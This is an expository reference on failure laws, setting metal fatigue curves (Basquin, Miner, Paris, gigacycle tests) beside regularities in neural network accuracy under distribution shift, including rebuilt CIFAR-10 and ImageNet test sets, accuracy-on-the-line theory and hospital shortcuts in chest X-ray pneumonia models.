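# Empirical regularities of neural network degradation under distribution shift

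## Fatigue curves, distribution shift and what would count as a failure law

A neural network learns a task from examples, such as labeled photographs or patient records with outcomes. It usually makes more mistakes when the data it is used on differ from the data it learned from, a difference called distribution shift. Researchers have found patterns in how much worse networks get. Across many image classifiers, for instance, accuracy on new data lies close to a straight line when plotted against accuracy on familiar data. Some of these patterns look regular enough to use for planning. A failure law is a rule that uses quantities measured beforehand to predict how often or when a system will fail. Whether these patterns qualify depends on what we require of such a law. Engineers have used one, the fatigue curve of a metal, for more than a century.

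### How engineers make and use a fatigue curve

A load far too small to break a metal part once can still break it if repeated often enough. Engineers call this fatigue. It became a practical problem with the steam engines and locomotives of the 19th century, when August Wöhler ran some of the first systematic tests, as Schijve recounts in *Fatigue of Structures and Materials in the 20th Century*. The basic test has changed little. A laboratory makes a batch of nearly identical specimens, loads each one back and forth in a machine at a fixed stress amplitude, and counts the cycles until it breaks. (Stress is force per unit of area, here in megapascals, MPa; the amplitude is half the difference between the highest and lowest stress.) Some specimens, called runouts, are still unbroken when the test stops, so engineers know only that their lives exceed the number of cycles counted. Repeating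 the test at several amplitudes gives the S–N curve, which plots stress amplitude against the number of cycles survived.

On logarithmic axes the points often lie near a straight line, and a formula that Basquin published in 1910 describes it:

σₐ = σ′f (2N)^b

Here σₐ is the stress amplitude and N is the number of cycles to failure. Each cycle reverses the load twice, so 2N is the number of reversals. The constant σ′f is the stress amplitude on the line at one reversal (2N = 1), and b is the line's slope, which is negative. Both constants depend on the material and its condition, and engineers measure them in tests.

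With illustrative values of σ′f = 900 MPa and b = −0.09, a part that must last 100,000 cycles (2N = 200,000) can bear a stress amplitude of about 300 MPa, because 200,000^(−0.09) is about 0.333. Solving the formula for life gives N = ½(σₐ/σ′f)^(1/b), where the exponent is about −11. Raising the stress by 10%, to 330 MPa, therefore reduces the life to 1.1^(−11.1), or 35%, of what it was. Designers need the curve because it is so steep that a modest error about the load becomes a large error about the life. Before any such part has broken, someone who has calculated the stress at a bolt hole can use the curve to estimate how long the part will last.

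Specimens from one batch do not all break at the same count, however. In a titanium test that Meeker, Escobar and colleagues (2022) analyse in *Modern Statistical Models and Methods for Estimating Fatigue-Life and Fatigue-Strength Distributions*, 37 specimens ran at the lowest of four stress levels. Nine broke. The other 28 were still whole when their tests stopped, after 30 to 46.5 million cycles. Statisticians therefore add a random term to Basquin's line:

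log N = β₀ + β₁ log S + σ_N ε

where S is the stress amplitude, ε is a random draw from a fixed distribution and σ_N sets the width of the scatter. Suppose, again for illustration, that ε is normal and σ_N is 0.5 in natural logarithms. Then half the parts in the example above outlast 100,000 cycles, but one in a thousand breaks before about 21,000. Safety depends on that one. For the turbine disks of commercial jet engines, the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the safe life at the lower 95% confidence bound on the number of flights that all but one disk in a thousand will survive, and airlines must retire a disk that reaches it. Lives also tend to scatter more widely at low stress than at high stress, so a σ_N estimated at one end of the curve can mislead at the other.

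Engineers usually account for varying loads in service with Miner's rule. If a part would last Nᵢ cycles at one amplitude, then nᵢ cycles at that amplitude use up the fraction nᵢ/Nᵢ of its life, and the part fails when the fractions add up to 1. In the example, 50,000 cycles at 300 MPa use half the life, and the remaining half lasts about 17,000 cycles at 330 MPa. Palmgren proposed the rule in 1924 without any physical derivation, because he needed an estimate and this was the simplest assumption. The rule works roughly, but when tests around 1960 applied the same loads to notched specimens in different orders, the lives differed by factors of about three, where the rule predicts no difference. Because the rule only adds up damage, it also can't represent how a single heavy load can lengthen a part's life by leaving the metal at the notch in compression, which slows the cracking there.

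Behind the curve there is a mechanism. Under repeated load, layers within the metal's crystals slide back and forth, and small cracks start, usually at the surface. Each further cycle lengthens a crack slightly. Around 1960 the electron microscope revealed fine ridges on broken surfaces, one for each load cycle. Paris and colleagues then found how fast cracks grow:

da/dN = C (ΔK)^m, with ΔK = β ΔS √(πa)

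The crack length is a, the swing in stress is ΔS, β is a factor for the shape of the part, and C and m are constants of the material. If β is constant, integrating this growth from a given starting length to a given final length gives a life proportional to ΔS^(−m), a power law like Basquin's. The match is loose because at low stress most of the life can pass before a proper crack forms. The equation also gives a reason to trust a laboratory result elsewhere, because two cracks with the same ΔK should grow at the same rate even if one is in a test strip and the other in a wing. Schijve reports that experiments have confirmed this in many cases. The prediction becomes doubtful for very small cracks and for loads so high that much of the metal around the crack tip deforms permanently.

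### Where fatigue laws fail

In many steels the S–N curve appears to flatten at low stress. Engineers took this flat region for a fatigue limit, a stress below which a component would last forever, typically based on tests of up to ten million cycles. Much longer tests were slow, since a billion cycles take three to four months at 100 cycles a second (Furuya, Hirukawa and Takeuchi, 2019, *Gigacycle fatigue in high strength steels*). Ultrasonic machines, which run at 20,000 cycles a second, can complete a billion cycles in a day.

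Longer tests found that many metals keep breaking. Bathias stated this conclusion in the title of *There is no infinite fatigue life in metallic materials* (1999). Bathias (2000) reported that the stress a metal can endure falls by about 10% in steels and about 30% in aluminium and nickel-based alloys between a million and a billion cycles. In *Mean‐stress sensitivity of an ultrahigh‐strength steel*, one specimen broke after 25.6 billion cycles.

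The title is still an overstatement. Furuya and colleagues accept a fatigue limit for conventional steels and find that it disappears in steels with a tensile strength above roughly 1,200 MPa. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2021) tested a railway-wheel steel for up to a billion cycles in *The Fatigue Behaviors of a Medium-Carbon Pearlitic Wheel-Steel with Elongated Sulfides* and found clear limits. But the limit was 400–410 MPa when they bent rotating specimens and 260–270 MPa when they loaded specimens ultrasonically along their length. So even where a fatigue limit exists, its value can depend partly on the test method.

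In short tests of high-strength steels, the crack that causes failure starts at the surface. In very long tests, it starts inside the metal at an inclusion, a speck of foreign material left over from steelmaking. The two processes have separate S–N curves, and tests that stopped at ten million cycles mostly recorded surface cracks. More tests of the same length would have made the estimate of the supposed fatigue limit more precise but would not have corrected its error.

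Inclusions also make it harder to predict a component's strength from tests on specimens. Furuya and colleagues describe tests of a spring steel in which specimens 7 mm across were distinctly weaker than specimens 3 mm across, because a larger volume of metal is more likely to contain a large inclusion. A curve from small specimens therefore overestimates the strength of a large part. They favour estimating the size of the largest inclusion in the component and predicting strength from that. Finding this better variable required knowledge of the mechanism.

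### Five requirements for a failure law

This history suggests five requirements. They are this reference's own yardstick and do not come from an engineering standard.

1. There is a load variable that someone can measure before the failure. For a metal part it is the stress amplitude, which a designer calculates from the forces and the shape.
2. The functional form is stable. The same kind of equation fits batch after batch, even though its constants differ from one alloy to another.
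3. The constants carry over to new cases without refitting. An engineer measures σ′f and b on specimens and applies them to a part that nobody has yet broken.
4. The scatter is known, so that a user can work out how bad the unlucky cases will be as well as the typical one.
5. The range of validity is known, and a mechanism explains it. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the next case lies inside the range.

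A fitted relationship is a forecast rather than a description only if it carries over without refitting. Anyone can fit a good line to results from two data sets once both are in, but by then the failures on the second set have already happened.

Range and mechanism need to be considered together because people often cannot directly test the conditions they care about. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models* (Clark, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes an amplifier circuit meant to run at 80°C. Waiting for it to wear out at that temperature would take too long, so engineers ran units at 150, 195 and 237°C for about six months. Estimating the circuit's life at 80°C from these tests requires assuming that higher temperatures speed up the same ageing process and do not start another. The high-temperature measurements alone cannot establish this.

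Fatigue laws meet these requirements unevenly. Schijve concludes that engineers understand fatigue well qualitatively but still cannot accurately predict the life of a real structure, which is why industry adds safety factors and tests whole components under realistic loads. It would be unfair to hold regularities for neural networks to a higher standard than fatigue laws meet. A regularity that was wrong by a factor of three in some cases would be comparable to Miner's rule, provided that its users knew the error could be that large.

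### The kinds of distribution shift

Write D for the source of the training data and D′ for the source of the data in use. Fresh examples from D are in-distribution (ID), even if the network has never seen them. Examples from a source that differs from D are out-of-distribution (OOD). Every example pairs an input x with a right answer y, and its probability splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

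The first factor describes which inputs occur, the second how answers depend on inputs. Either can change.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the rule that assigns labels to them does not. For example, a network might learn to read road signs from photographs taken at midday and then have to read them at dusk. A stop sign is still a stop sign, but the network may misread it because it has learned only an approximation to the correct rule. Training did not force that approximation to be good for inputs that were rare or absent in the training data.

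In Y|X shift, the relation between inputs and outcome changes, often because of something the data do not record. Suppose a bank trains a network to predict loan repayment from applicants' income, age and debts, and interest rates then rise. The mix of incomes, ages and debts among applicants stays the same, but applicants with any given record are now less likely to repay. Even a network that had learned the old relation perfectly would overestimate repayment.

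The mix of subgroups can also change. Suppose a network is right for 98% of cases in group A and 70% in group B, and that A supplies 90% of the training data. Its ID accuracy is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.70, or 95.2%. If the two groups are equally common in use, accuracy drops to 84%, although accuracy within each group is unchanged. Saria and Subbaswamy warn in *Tutorial* (2019) that a high average can hide very poor results for a group with few examples. How a change in the mix is classified depends partly on which variables were recorded. It is a covariate shift if the inputs reveal the group, but it shows up as a Y|X shift if they do not and the groups differ in how answers depend on inputs.

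Sometimes the network causes the shift. Saria and Subbaswamy point out that a decision-support tool can change the practice that produced its training data, so later data reflect the tool's advice.

### Why the classical bounds do not predict the drop

If stress is the load variable for steel, the obvious counterpart for a network is the distance between D and D′. Theorists have long had results of this form:

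|acc_D − acc_D′| ≤ d(D, D′)

where acc_D is the network's accuracy on data from D. The simplest case takes one line to prove. Let d be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any single event. "The network answers correctly" is an event, and its probability is the accuracy. The accuracies therefore cannot differ by more than d.

That distance covers the right answers as well as the inputs, and in practice the right answers for D′ are usually missing. Domain adaptation, the study of how to reuse a model on a new source of data, has a classical bound for two-class problems that compares inputs only:

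err_D′(h) ≤ err_D(h) + Δ + λ

Here h is the model and err is its error rate. Δ is the largest difference between D and D′ in how often any two models of the same class disagree. One can estimate it without knowing the correct answers. λ is the lowest sum of errors on D and D′ that any single model in the class can reach. If the relation between inputs and answers has changed, λ may be large, and one can detect this only with correct answers from D′.

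Both inequalities are theorems, so they hold for every network and every shift that meets their assumptions, but they are weak forecasts. With an ID accuracy of 95% and a total variation distance of 0.3, OOD accuracy can be anywhere from 65% to 100%. In the subgroup example, group A's share falls from 90% to 50%, so the distance is 0.4 if inputs from the two groups never coincide. The bound therefore allows a drop of 40 points, while the actual drop is 11.2 points.

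More data would not close that gap, because the distance leaves out how the network responds to the change. Suppose two cameras differ only in one corner pixel, which is always black in images from the first and always white in images from the second. No image from one camera could have come from the other, so the distance takes its maximum value of 1. A network that ignores the pixel loses no accuracy, while one that relies on it may do no better than guessing. The distance is the same for both networks, so a formula that uses only the distance cannot predict both results correctly.

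In the subgroup case, the drop of 11.2 points equals the change in group A's share (0.4), which describes the shift, times the difference in accuracy between the groups (0.28), which describes the network. A useful load variable for neural networks would have to capture both and be measurable before the failures appear.

### What reliability engineers find missing

Reliability engineering tries to ensure that products perform as intended, without failure and within stated limits. Saria and Subbaswamy wrote in 2019 that machine learning, unlike the fields that build bridges and run nuclear plants, "fundamentally lacks a framework for reasoning about failures". Engineers test conventional software against a written operational profile, a statistical description of how people will use the program, and industry standards support the practice. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for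 Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) reported knowing of only two recent studies that had explicitly used an operational profile to test machine-learning components. Without such a profile, an engineer has no stated D′ against which to measure a shift.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, are more hopeful about the framework. They argue that the established methods still apply to AI but that a shortage of suitable records holds the field back. There is no agreed definition of a failure, and average benchmark accuracy measures what a system can do, not how dependably it does it over a period of use. Records seldom include exposure, the amount of use during which the failures occurred.

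Their analysis of self-driving cars on Californian roads shows how much exposure matters. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo's cars dropped out of autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times. The rates per thousand miles were 0.083 for Waymo and 0.593 for Zoox, so Zoox had about a quarter as many events but about seven times the rate. For an AI agent that uses software tools, the counterpart of mileage could be hours of work or tool calls. These have to be logged before anyone can tell, for example, whether an agent fails at a steady rate per step of a task.

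Pan and colleagues also find that "stress" needs a new meaning when the system under test is an AI. They use it to cover rephrased queries, unbalanced training data and web content planted to mislead an agent, which have no common unit comparable to the megapascal. An engineer would need a way to convert the failure rate under deliberately hostile inputs into a failure rate in ordinary use, as a model of ageing does for the overheated circuit. Developers also keep changing AI systems, whereas a steel bar is the same alloy in the bridge as it was in the test. Pan and colleagues treat evidence about a system as expired once its model, stored documents or tools have changed, and they want any affected part tested again.

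## The straight line between accuracy on familiar and on shifted data

By 2018, researchers had spent almost ten years tuning image classifiers against the same few test sets, so a network's high score on a set of 10,000 images might partly reflect overfitting to those images. To check for this, researchers collected new images in the same way as the old ones and retested the models. They found little sign of overfitting, but the new scores lay on a straight line when plotted against the old.

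### Two rebuilt test sets

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 colour images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Its makers started from a much larger and messier collection, Tiny Images, and paid students to pick out clean examples. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) repeated the procedure in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*. They traced the CIFAR-10 images back to the search keywords that had produced them and drew new images from the same keywords in the same proportions. The proportions matter, since the most common keyword in the airplane class is "stealth bomber". One author selected images as the students had, and another checked the selections as the original researchers had. The team ran no classifier on the new images until the set of about 2,000 was complete.

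Most of the deep networks tested lost between 4 and 10 percentage points of accuracy. VGG and ResNet models, two widely used families, fell from about 93% to about 85%.

A year later Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did the same for ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. They gathered candidate photos from Flickr, had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk check the labels, and kept 10,000 images, now known as ImageNet-V2. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and, with a wider range of models, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, which started the deep-learning boom in image recognition, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. On one measure, the loss equaled about five years of progress.

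The order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet was 64th on the old images and 64th on the new, one large ResNet was 21st on both, and the top model slipped to third. Old accuracy predicted new accuracy closely:

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7%

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2%

These slopes are the main evidence against overfitting. If years of tuning had fitted models to the old test images, the latest models would have benefited most, and their gains should be smaller on new images, giving a slope below 1. Instead, each point gained on the old images came with a gain of more than a point on the new ones. Chance can't explain the drop either, since 10,000 images are enough to measure accuracy to within about one point. Recht and colleagues could not exclude a kind of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on new images by the same amount, but they thought it more likely that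 the new images were slightly harder. The added difficulty may apply only to networks, since people did about equally well on both sets in a small experiment on CIFAR-10.

Small changes in how images are selected can make them harder in this sense. Recht and colleagues recorded each candidate photograph's selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it showed the class in question. They then built three correctly labelled test sets from one pool of Flickr images. Compared with the original ImageNet images, models did 2.1 points better on the set with an average selection frequency of 0.93, 3.2 points worse at 0.85, and 11.8 points worse at 0.73. That 14-point spread is about as large as the spread among all the convolutional networks after AlexNet in the study.

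### A bias in the replication

The version meant to match the original had the largest drop in accuracy. Its images had an average selection frequency of 0.73, against 0.71 for the original images, so they should have been slightly easier. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explained why they were not.

Their explanation uses an analogy with coins. Suppose there is a pile of trick coins that always land heads and a large pile of fair ones, and every coin is flipped ten times. About one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time. Matching the piles by number of heads would pair these fair coins with the trick coins, a mistake that further flips would reveal. Selection frequencies are noisy in the same way, because each comes from about ten workers. The Flickr pool contained many doubtful images, and some got a high selection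 frequency by luck. ImageNet's images had already been filtered years earlier, so a high frequency for one of them was more likely to be accurate.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose the true selection frequencies follow a Beta(a + 1, b) distribution in ImageNet and a Beta(a, b) distribution in the Flickr pool. If n workers judge each image, only a fraction n/(n + a + b) of the matched set follows ImageNet's distribution, and the rest looks like the unfiltered pool. With n = 10 and a = b = 2, the rest is 29% of the new test set.

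Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image again. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this difference reduced the accuracy drop from 11.7 ± 1.0 points to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. The adjusted accuracies still lay on a line, but its slope fell from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09. The ImageNet slope is therefore weaker evidence against overfitting than it first seemed, though it still shows no sign of diminishing returns.

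Selection frequency is a promising load variable because it can be measured without running a network and predicts accuracy well. But ten readings per image were too few to estimate it reliably, and the resulting error more than tripled the apparent drop in accuracy.

### Three thousand models

Two rebuilt test sets are limited evidence for a general rule. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) therefore trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations, on shifts that ranged from a change of annotators to a change of continent. The models included many neural networks and older methods that have little in common with them, such as nearest neighbours, random forests and logistic regression. For each pair of data sources, they plotted every model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy.

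They did not plot the raw percentages. A straight line through percentages can't hold over the whole range: the CIFAR-10 formula above gives 0% on the new images for a model that scores 43% on the old, although blind guessing among ten classes gets 10% on either. The probit transform avoids this. It replaces an accuracy by the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. Accuracy-on-the-line is the finding that

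Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = a · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + b

holds closely across models, where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform and the slope a and intercept b belong to the particular shift. The table gives R², the share of the variation between models that the fitted line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a second rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, same classes but images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
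| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Rendered objects | The same objects on other textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras at other sites | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras at other sites | 63 | 0.536 |

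The satellite result is perhaps the most useful of these, because nobody designed that shift as a test. The models classify how land is used, and the linear relationship held whether Miller and colleagues scored them on the whole world or only on the region where the models did worst, usually Africa. The wildlife camera result is the weak one, because many species appear in ten test images or fewer, which makes the scores uncertain.

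How a model reaches its ID accuracy seems to make almost no difference to its accuracy on shifted data. Miller and colleagues varied the depth and learning rate of their CIFAR-10 networks, saved a copy after each of 350 passes through the training data, and trained others on as little as a fiftieth of it. All of these changes moved models along the line. A half-trained network and a fully trained but cruder model that both score 80% on CIFAR-10 will therefore score about the same on the rebuilt test set. Recht and colleagues had earlier found that a network trained to resist adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool a classifier) also fell almost exactly on the line for CIFAR-10.

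When models range from very poor to very good, R² can be high even if the line predicts some models' accuracy badly. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) compares two fits to the same 66 ImageNet models. A line through the raw percentages had an R² of 0.988 but missed one model by 4.4 points, while the probit line had an R² of 0.998 and missed by at most 1.0 point. Miller and colleagues conjecture that on the cleaner shifts, every model that learns only from the original training data, by minimising its average error there, lies within one point of the line.

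### What a slope of 0.7 means

Suppose the line for some shift has a slope of 0.7 and an intercept of zero. A model with 90% ID accuracy has a probit of 1.28. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.90, which the normal curve converts to an OOD accuracy of about 82%. For a model with 99% ID accuracy, the probit is 2.33, the product is 1.63, and the OOD accuracy is about 95%.

The better model loses fewer percentage points of accuracy, 4 against 8, but its error rate grows by a larger factor. The weaker model's error rate rises from 10% to 18%, not quite double, while the better model's rises from 1% to about 5%. At 99.9% ID accuracy, the error rate would rise fifteenfold. The first CIFAR-10 replication had already shown this pattern, with some of the best networks making three times as many errors on the new images and simpler ones about twice as many. Getting an error rate of 1% under this shift requires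 an ID error rate of about 0.045%, or one in 2,200. Whether better models count as "more robust" therefore depends on whether robustness is measured by the drop in accuracy or by the ratio of error rates.

### Why there should be a line at all

The probit line is a property of the models people actually train, since accuracy itself does not force points onto it. For example, suppose a good classifier's answers are replaced with guesses on a random fraction of images. As that fraction grows, the ID and OOD accuracies trace a straight line in raw percentages, which becomes a curve on probit axes. Miller and colleagues note that such mixtures lie above the line for CIFAR-10, though they are less accurate than the original classifier on both kinds of data.

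Recht and colleagues had sketched an early explanation. They assumed that each image has a difficulty t, each model has a skill s, and the model classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s − t). If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation w, a model's accuracy on that set is Φ((s − m)/√(w² + 1)). The probit of accuracy is then linear in skill on each test set, so plotting the probit accuracies of many models on two sets gives a straight line. Harder images in the shifted set lower the line, and a wider spread of difficulty there flattens it. Recht and colleagues warned against treating this as the true explanation. Difficulty is defined here only by which images models get wrong, so it can't be measured in advance.

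Miller and colleagues start from the data instead. Their theory concerns two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each input x is a list of d numbers, namely y times a fixed vector μ plus independent normal noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The inputs thus form two round clouds, centred on μ and −μ. A linear classifier has a vector of weights θ and answers with the sign of θ·x. It is right when y(θ·x) is positive. That quantity is normal with mean θ·μ and standard deviation ‖θ‖σ, so

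Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) = θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ)

The shift turns μ into αμ + βΔ and σ into γσ. Here α is the share of the old signal that survives, γ is the factor by which the noise grows, and Δ is a random direction in which the clouds move by an amount β. Putting the new values into the formula gives

Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ/‖θ‖)

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. The second term differs from model to model and would scatter the points if it were large. But in high dimensions, a random direction is nearly orthogonal to any direction chosen independently of it, so θ·Δ/‖θ‖ is typically about 1/√d. By the theorem, a model's distance from the line is at most (β/γσ)·√(2 ln(2/δ)/d) with probability at least 1 − δ.

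In their simulation, Miller and colleagues set d = 100,000, α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and σ ≈ 0.032. This gives a slope of 0.7, as in the worked example, and a typical deviation from the line of 0.05 on the probit scale. For a model with 90% ID accuracy, that means an OOD accuracy within about 1.3 points of 82%. On this account, the line is tight because images have so many dimensions. With only 1,000 dimensions, the typical deviation would be 0.5, and the same model's OOD accuracy could easily be as low as 65% or as high as 92%.

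The linear relationship depends on θ and Δ being independent. It fails if an adversary who knows the model chooses Δ to point directly opposite θ. This also happens with real networks. Under one standard attack, ordinary CIFAR-10 networks get 0 to 10% of images right, while a network trained to withstand the attack gets about 65% right and still scores 91% on unaltered images. Data from a third source can also contain information about Δ, which may be why some pretrained models lie off the line.

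### A test with two kinds of noise

The theory also predicts that some non-adversarial shifts break the linear relationship. Suppose the clouds are stretched more in some directions than in others, with covariance matrix Σ. The ID probit is then θ·μ/√(θᵀΣθ). If the shift changes only the noise, the probit on the shifted data has the same form, with a new matrix Σ′. The ratio of the two probits is the same for every model only if Σ′ is a multiple of Σ. Isotropic noise, which has equal strength in every pixel, adds a multiple of the identity matrix to Σ. When the clouds are stretched, the result is not a multiple of Σ, so models with the same ID accuracy can differ in accuracy on the shifted data.

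The distribution of photographs is stretched in this way. Neighbouring pixels tend to vary together, so most of the variation is in broad patches of light and colour, and little is in fine detail. Isotropic noise obscures the fine detail first, so it lowers accuracy more for models that rely on that detail.

Miller and colleagues already knew that isotropic noise gave one of the worst linear fits among the CIFAR-10 corruptions, with an R² of 0.44. They then predicted that noise with the same covariance as the images would restore the linear relationship. When they added such noise to the same test images, the R² was 0.93.

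This is good evidence, since there was no obvious reason to expect a theory about linear classifiers and Gaussian data to hold for deep networks and photographs. But it is a single experiment on one data set, and 0.93 is still lower than the fits for rebuilt test sets. Miller and colleagues could not explain why fog gives a clean line when isotropic noise does not, or why many corruptions give straighter lines on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. They concede that their model, like the earlier one based on skill and difficulty, does not predict where in real data a line will occur.

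### Models that make the same mistakes

Mania and Sra derive the line without assuming any particular distribution. They start by observing that image classifiers tend to fail on the same images. If two models with accuracies of 70% and 80% made independent errors, the weaker model would be right and the stronger one wrong on 0.7 × 0.2, or 14%, of images. Mania and Sra call the share of images where this happens the dominance probability. Among 66 ImageNet models, it was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for three-quarters of pairs.

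The argument is easiest to follow when the share is zero, meaning a better model gets right everything a worse one does. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80%. The images then fall into four groups: 60% that all three get right, 10% that only the better two get right, 10% that only the best gets right, and 20% that all three get wrong. A shift changes the size of these groups. If the first group shrinks to 50% and each of the two middle groups to 8%, the models score 50%, 58% and 66%, and the three points lie exactly on a line. The middle model leaves the line only if the two middle groups change by different factors. In an extreme case, where the first of these two groups grows to 40% and the second shrinks to zero, the models score 50%, 90% and 90%, and the middle model is 20 percentage points above the line through the other two.

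Similar models are therefore not enough for a straight line, and the shift must also affect such groups of images roughly equally. Mania and Sra checked this on 274,560 groups, covering every trio of the 66 models. Between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, each group's share of the images changed by a factor of 0.69 to 1.38, to within one percentage point. If three perfectly ordered models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, a shift within those limits can put the middle model at most 5.5 points off the line through the other two. With dominance probabilities of up to 5%, the maximum is 8.4 points. If the three models made their errors independently, a shift of the same size could put the middle model 16 points off.

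These limits allow more scatter than the data show. The actual points lie within about one percentage point of the probit line, and the theory doesn't explain most of that precision. It also gives no reason to prefer the probit transform, and two straight segments through the raw percentages fit the 66 models almost as well, with an R² of 0.997. The general guarantee is weak on CIFAR-10 because some rare groups grow by a much larger factor. Mania and Sra leave open whether models are so alike because of their shared training data, their similar designs or something else. This limits the argument's use in forecasting, because a model built in a new way might not share the old mistakes, and the argument would then give no reason to expect it to fall on the line.

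### A new slope and intercept for every shift

Judged against the fatigue curve, accuracy-on-the-line has a form that holds widely, but its constants are hard to predict. The same equation fits rebuilt test sets, satellite images and artificial fog, and Miller and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect a line on shifts similar to one that has already produced a line. In raw percentages, the slope was 1.69 for one careful replication and 1.11 for another by the same team. Three test sets from a single pool of photographs differed by 14 points in average accuracy, and more accurate measurements from annotators changed the ImageNet slope again. The theories don't supply the constants. Calculating α and γ requires knowing how the classes are distributed in the shifted data, and Mania and Sra computed their factors from labelled images in both the familiar and the shifted data.

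Fitting the line therefore requires labeling a sample from the shifted source and running several models on it. The labels give those models' OOD accuracy directly, so the line is useful only for other models. Once the slope and intercept are known, a developer can train a new network on the same data, measure only its ID accuracy, and forecast its OOD accuracy without further labels. The same slope and intercept apply across models, but a different shift requires a new fit.

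As long as the slope is positive, the model with the higher ID accuracy also has the higher OOD accuracy, so choosing between models doesn't require knowing the line's exact slope and intercept. Miller and colleagues suggest that benchmarks such as ImageNet are a more reliable guide to the relative merit of models than to their absolute accuracy on new data. Even the ranking isn't reliable everywhere, since they found no precise line on tissue slides from a new hospital. Where there is a line, a user can rank models correctly and still not know how far their accuracy will drop. Suppose two hospitals both have lines with slope 0.7, one with an intercept of 0 and the other with −0.5. A model with 95% ID accuracy would score about 88% at the first and 74% at the second, but a user couldn't predict this difference from its ID score without labeled cases from each hospital.

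## Shortcut learning: chest X-ray models that fail at new hospitals

A model can do much worse at one hospital than at another because some of what it learned was about the hospitals rather than the disease. Chest X-rays are the best-studied example. Several hospitals have released large collections, so researchers can train a network on images from one place and test it on those from another.

### A pneumonia model and three hospital systems

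Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained an image classifier on the combined NIH and Mount Sinai images to detect pneumonia, then tested it on other patients from those two sources and on the Indiana images. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen patient without it (0.5 for random guessing).

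The model's AUC was 0.931 on the mixed NIH and Mount Sinai test set and 0.815 in Indiana. The first figure also overstates how well the model detected pneumonia from the lungs, since its AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. The mixed figure was higher because the pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH. If every sick patient in the mixed test set is paired with every healthy one, the sick patient comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH in about 73% of pairs. Ranking patients by hospital alone orders all of these pairs correctly. It does no better than chance on the 25% or so in which both patients come from the same hospital, which brings its AUC to about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this ranking.

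A second network, trained to tell the hospitals apart, correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The small metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right differ between hospitals, but the network could identify the source without them. In a typical NIH image, 36 of 49 regions were each enough to do so with near certainty. Another network separated images from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different makers, and one department stored its images with the colours inverted, which the researchers noticed only when they inspected the images by hand.

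A network can recognise the hospital, but the pneumonia model may not have relied on that information. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, and only the split of cases between the hospitals changed. The second column of the table is calculated from the rates.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from knowing the hospital only | AUC on the mixed test set | AUC in Indiana |
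|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital carried no information about pneumonia, the model did equally well on the mixed test set and in Indiana. When it carried a lot, the gap grew to as much as 0.26. The five models ranked in exactly the opposite order in Indiana and on the mixed test set, although Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so each of its figures is uncertain by about 0.09 either way. Stronger shortcuts gave larger gaps, but the strength of the shortcut did not fully predict the gap. The hospital was equally informative in the two most lopsided training sets, yet their gaps were 0.26 and 0.17.

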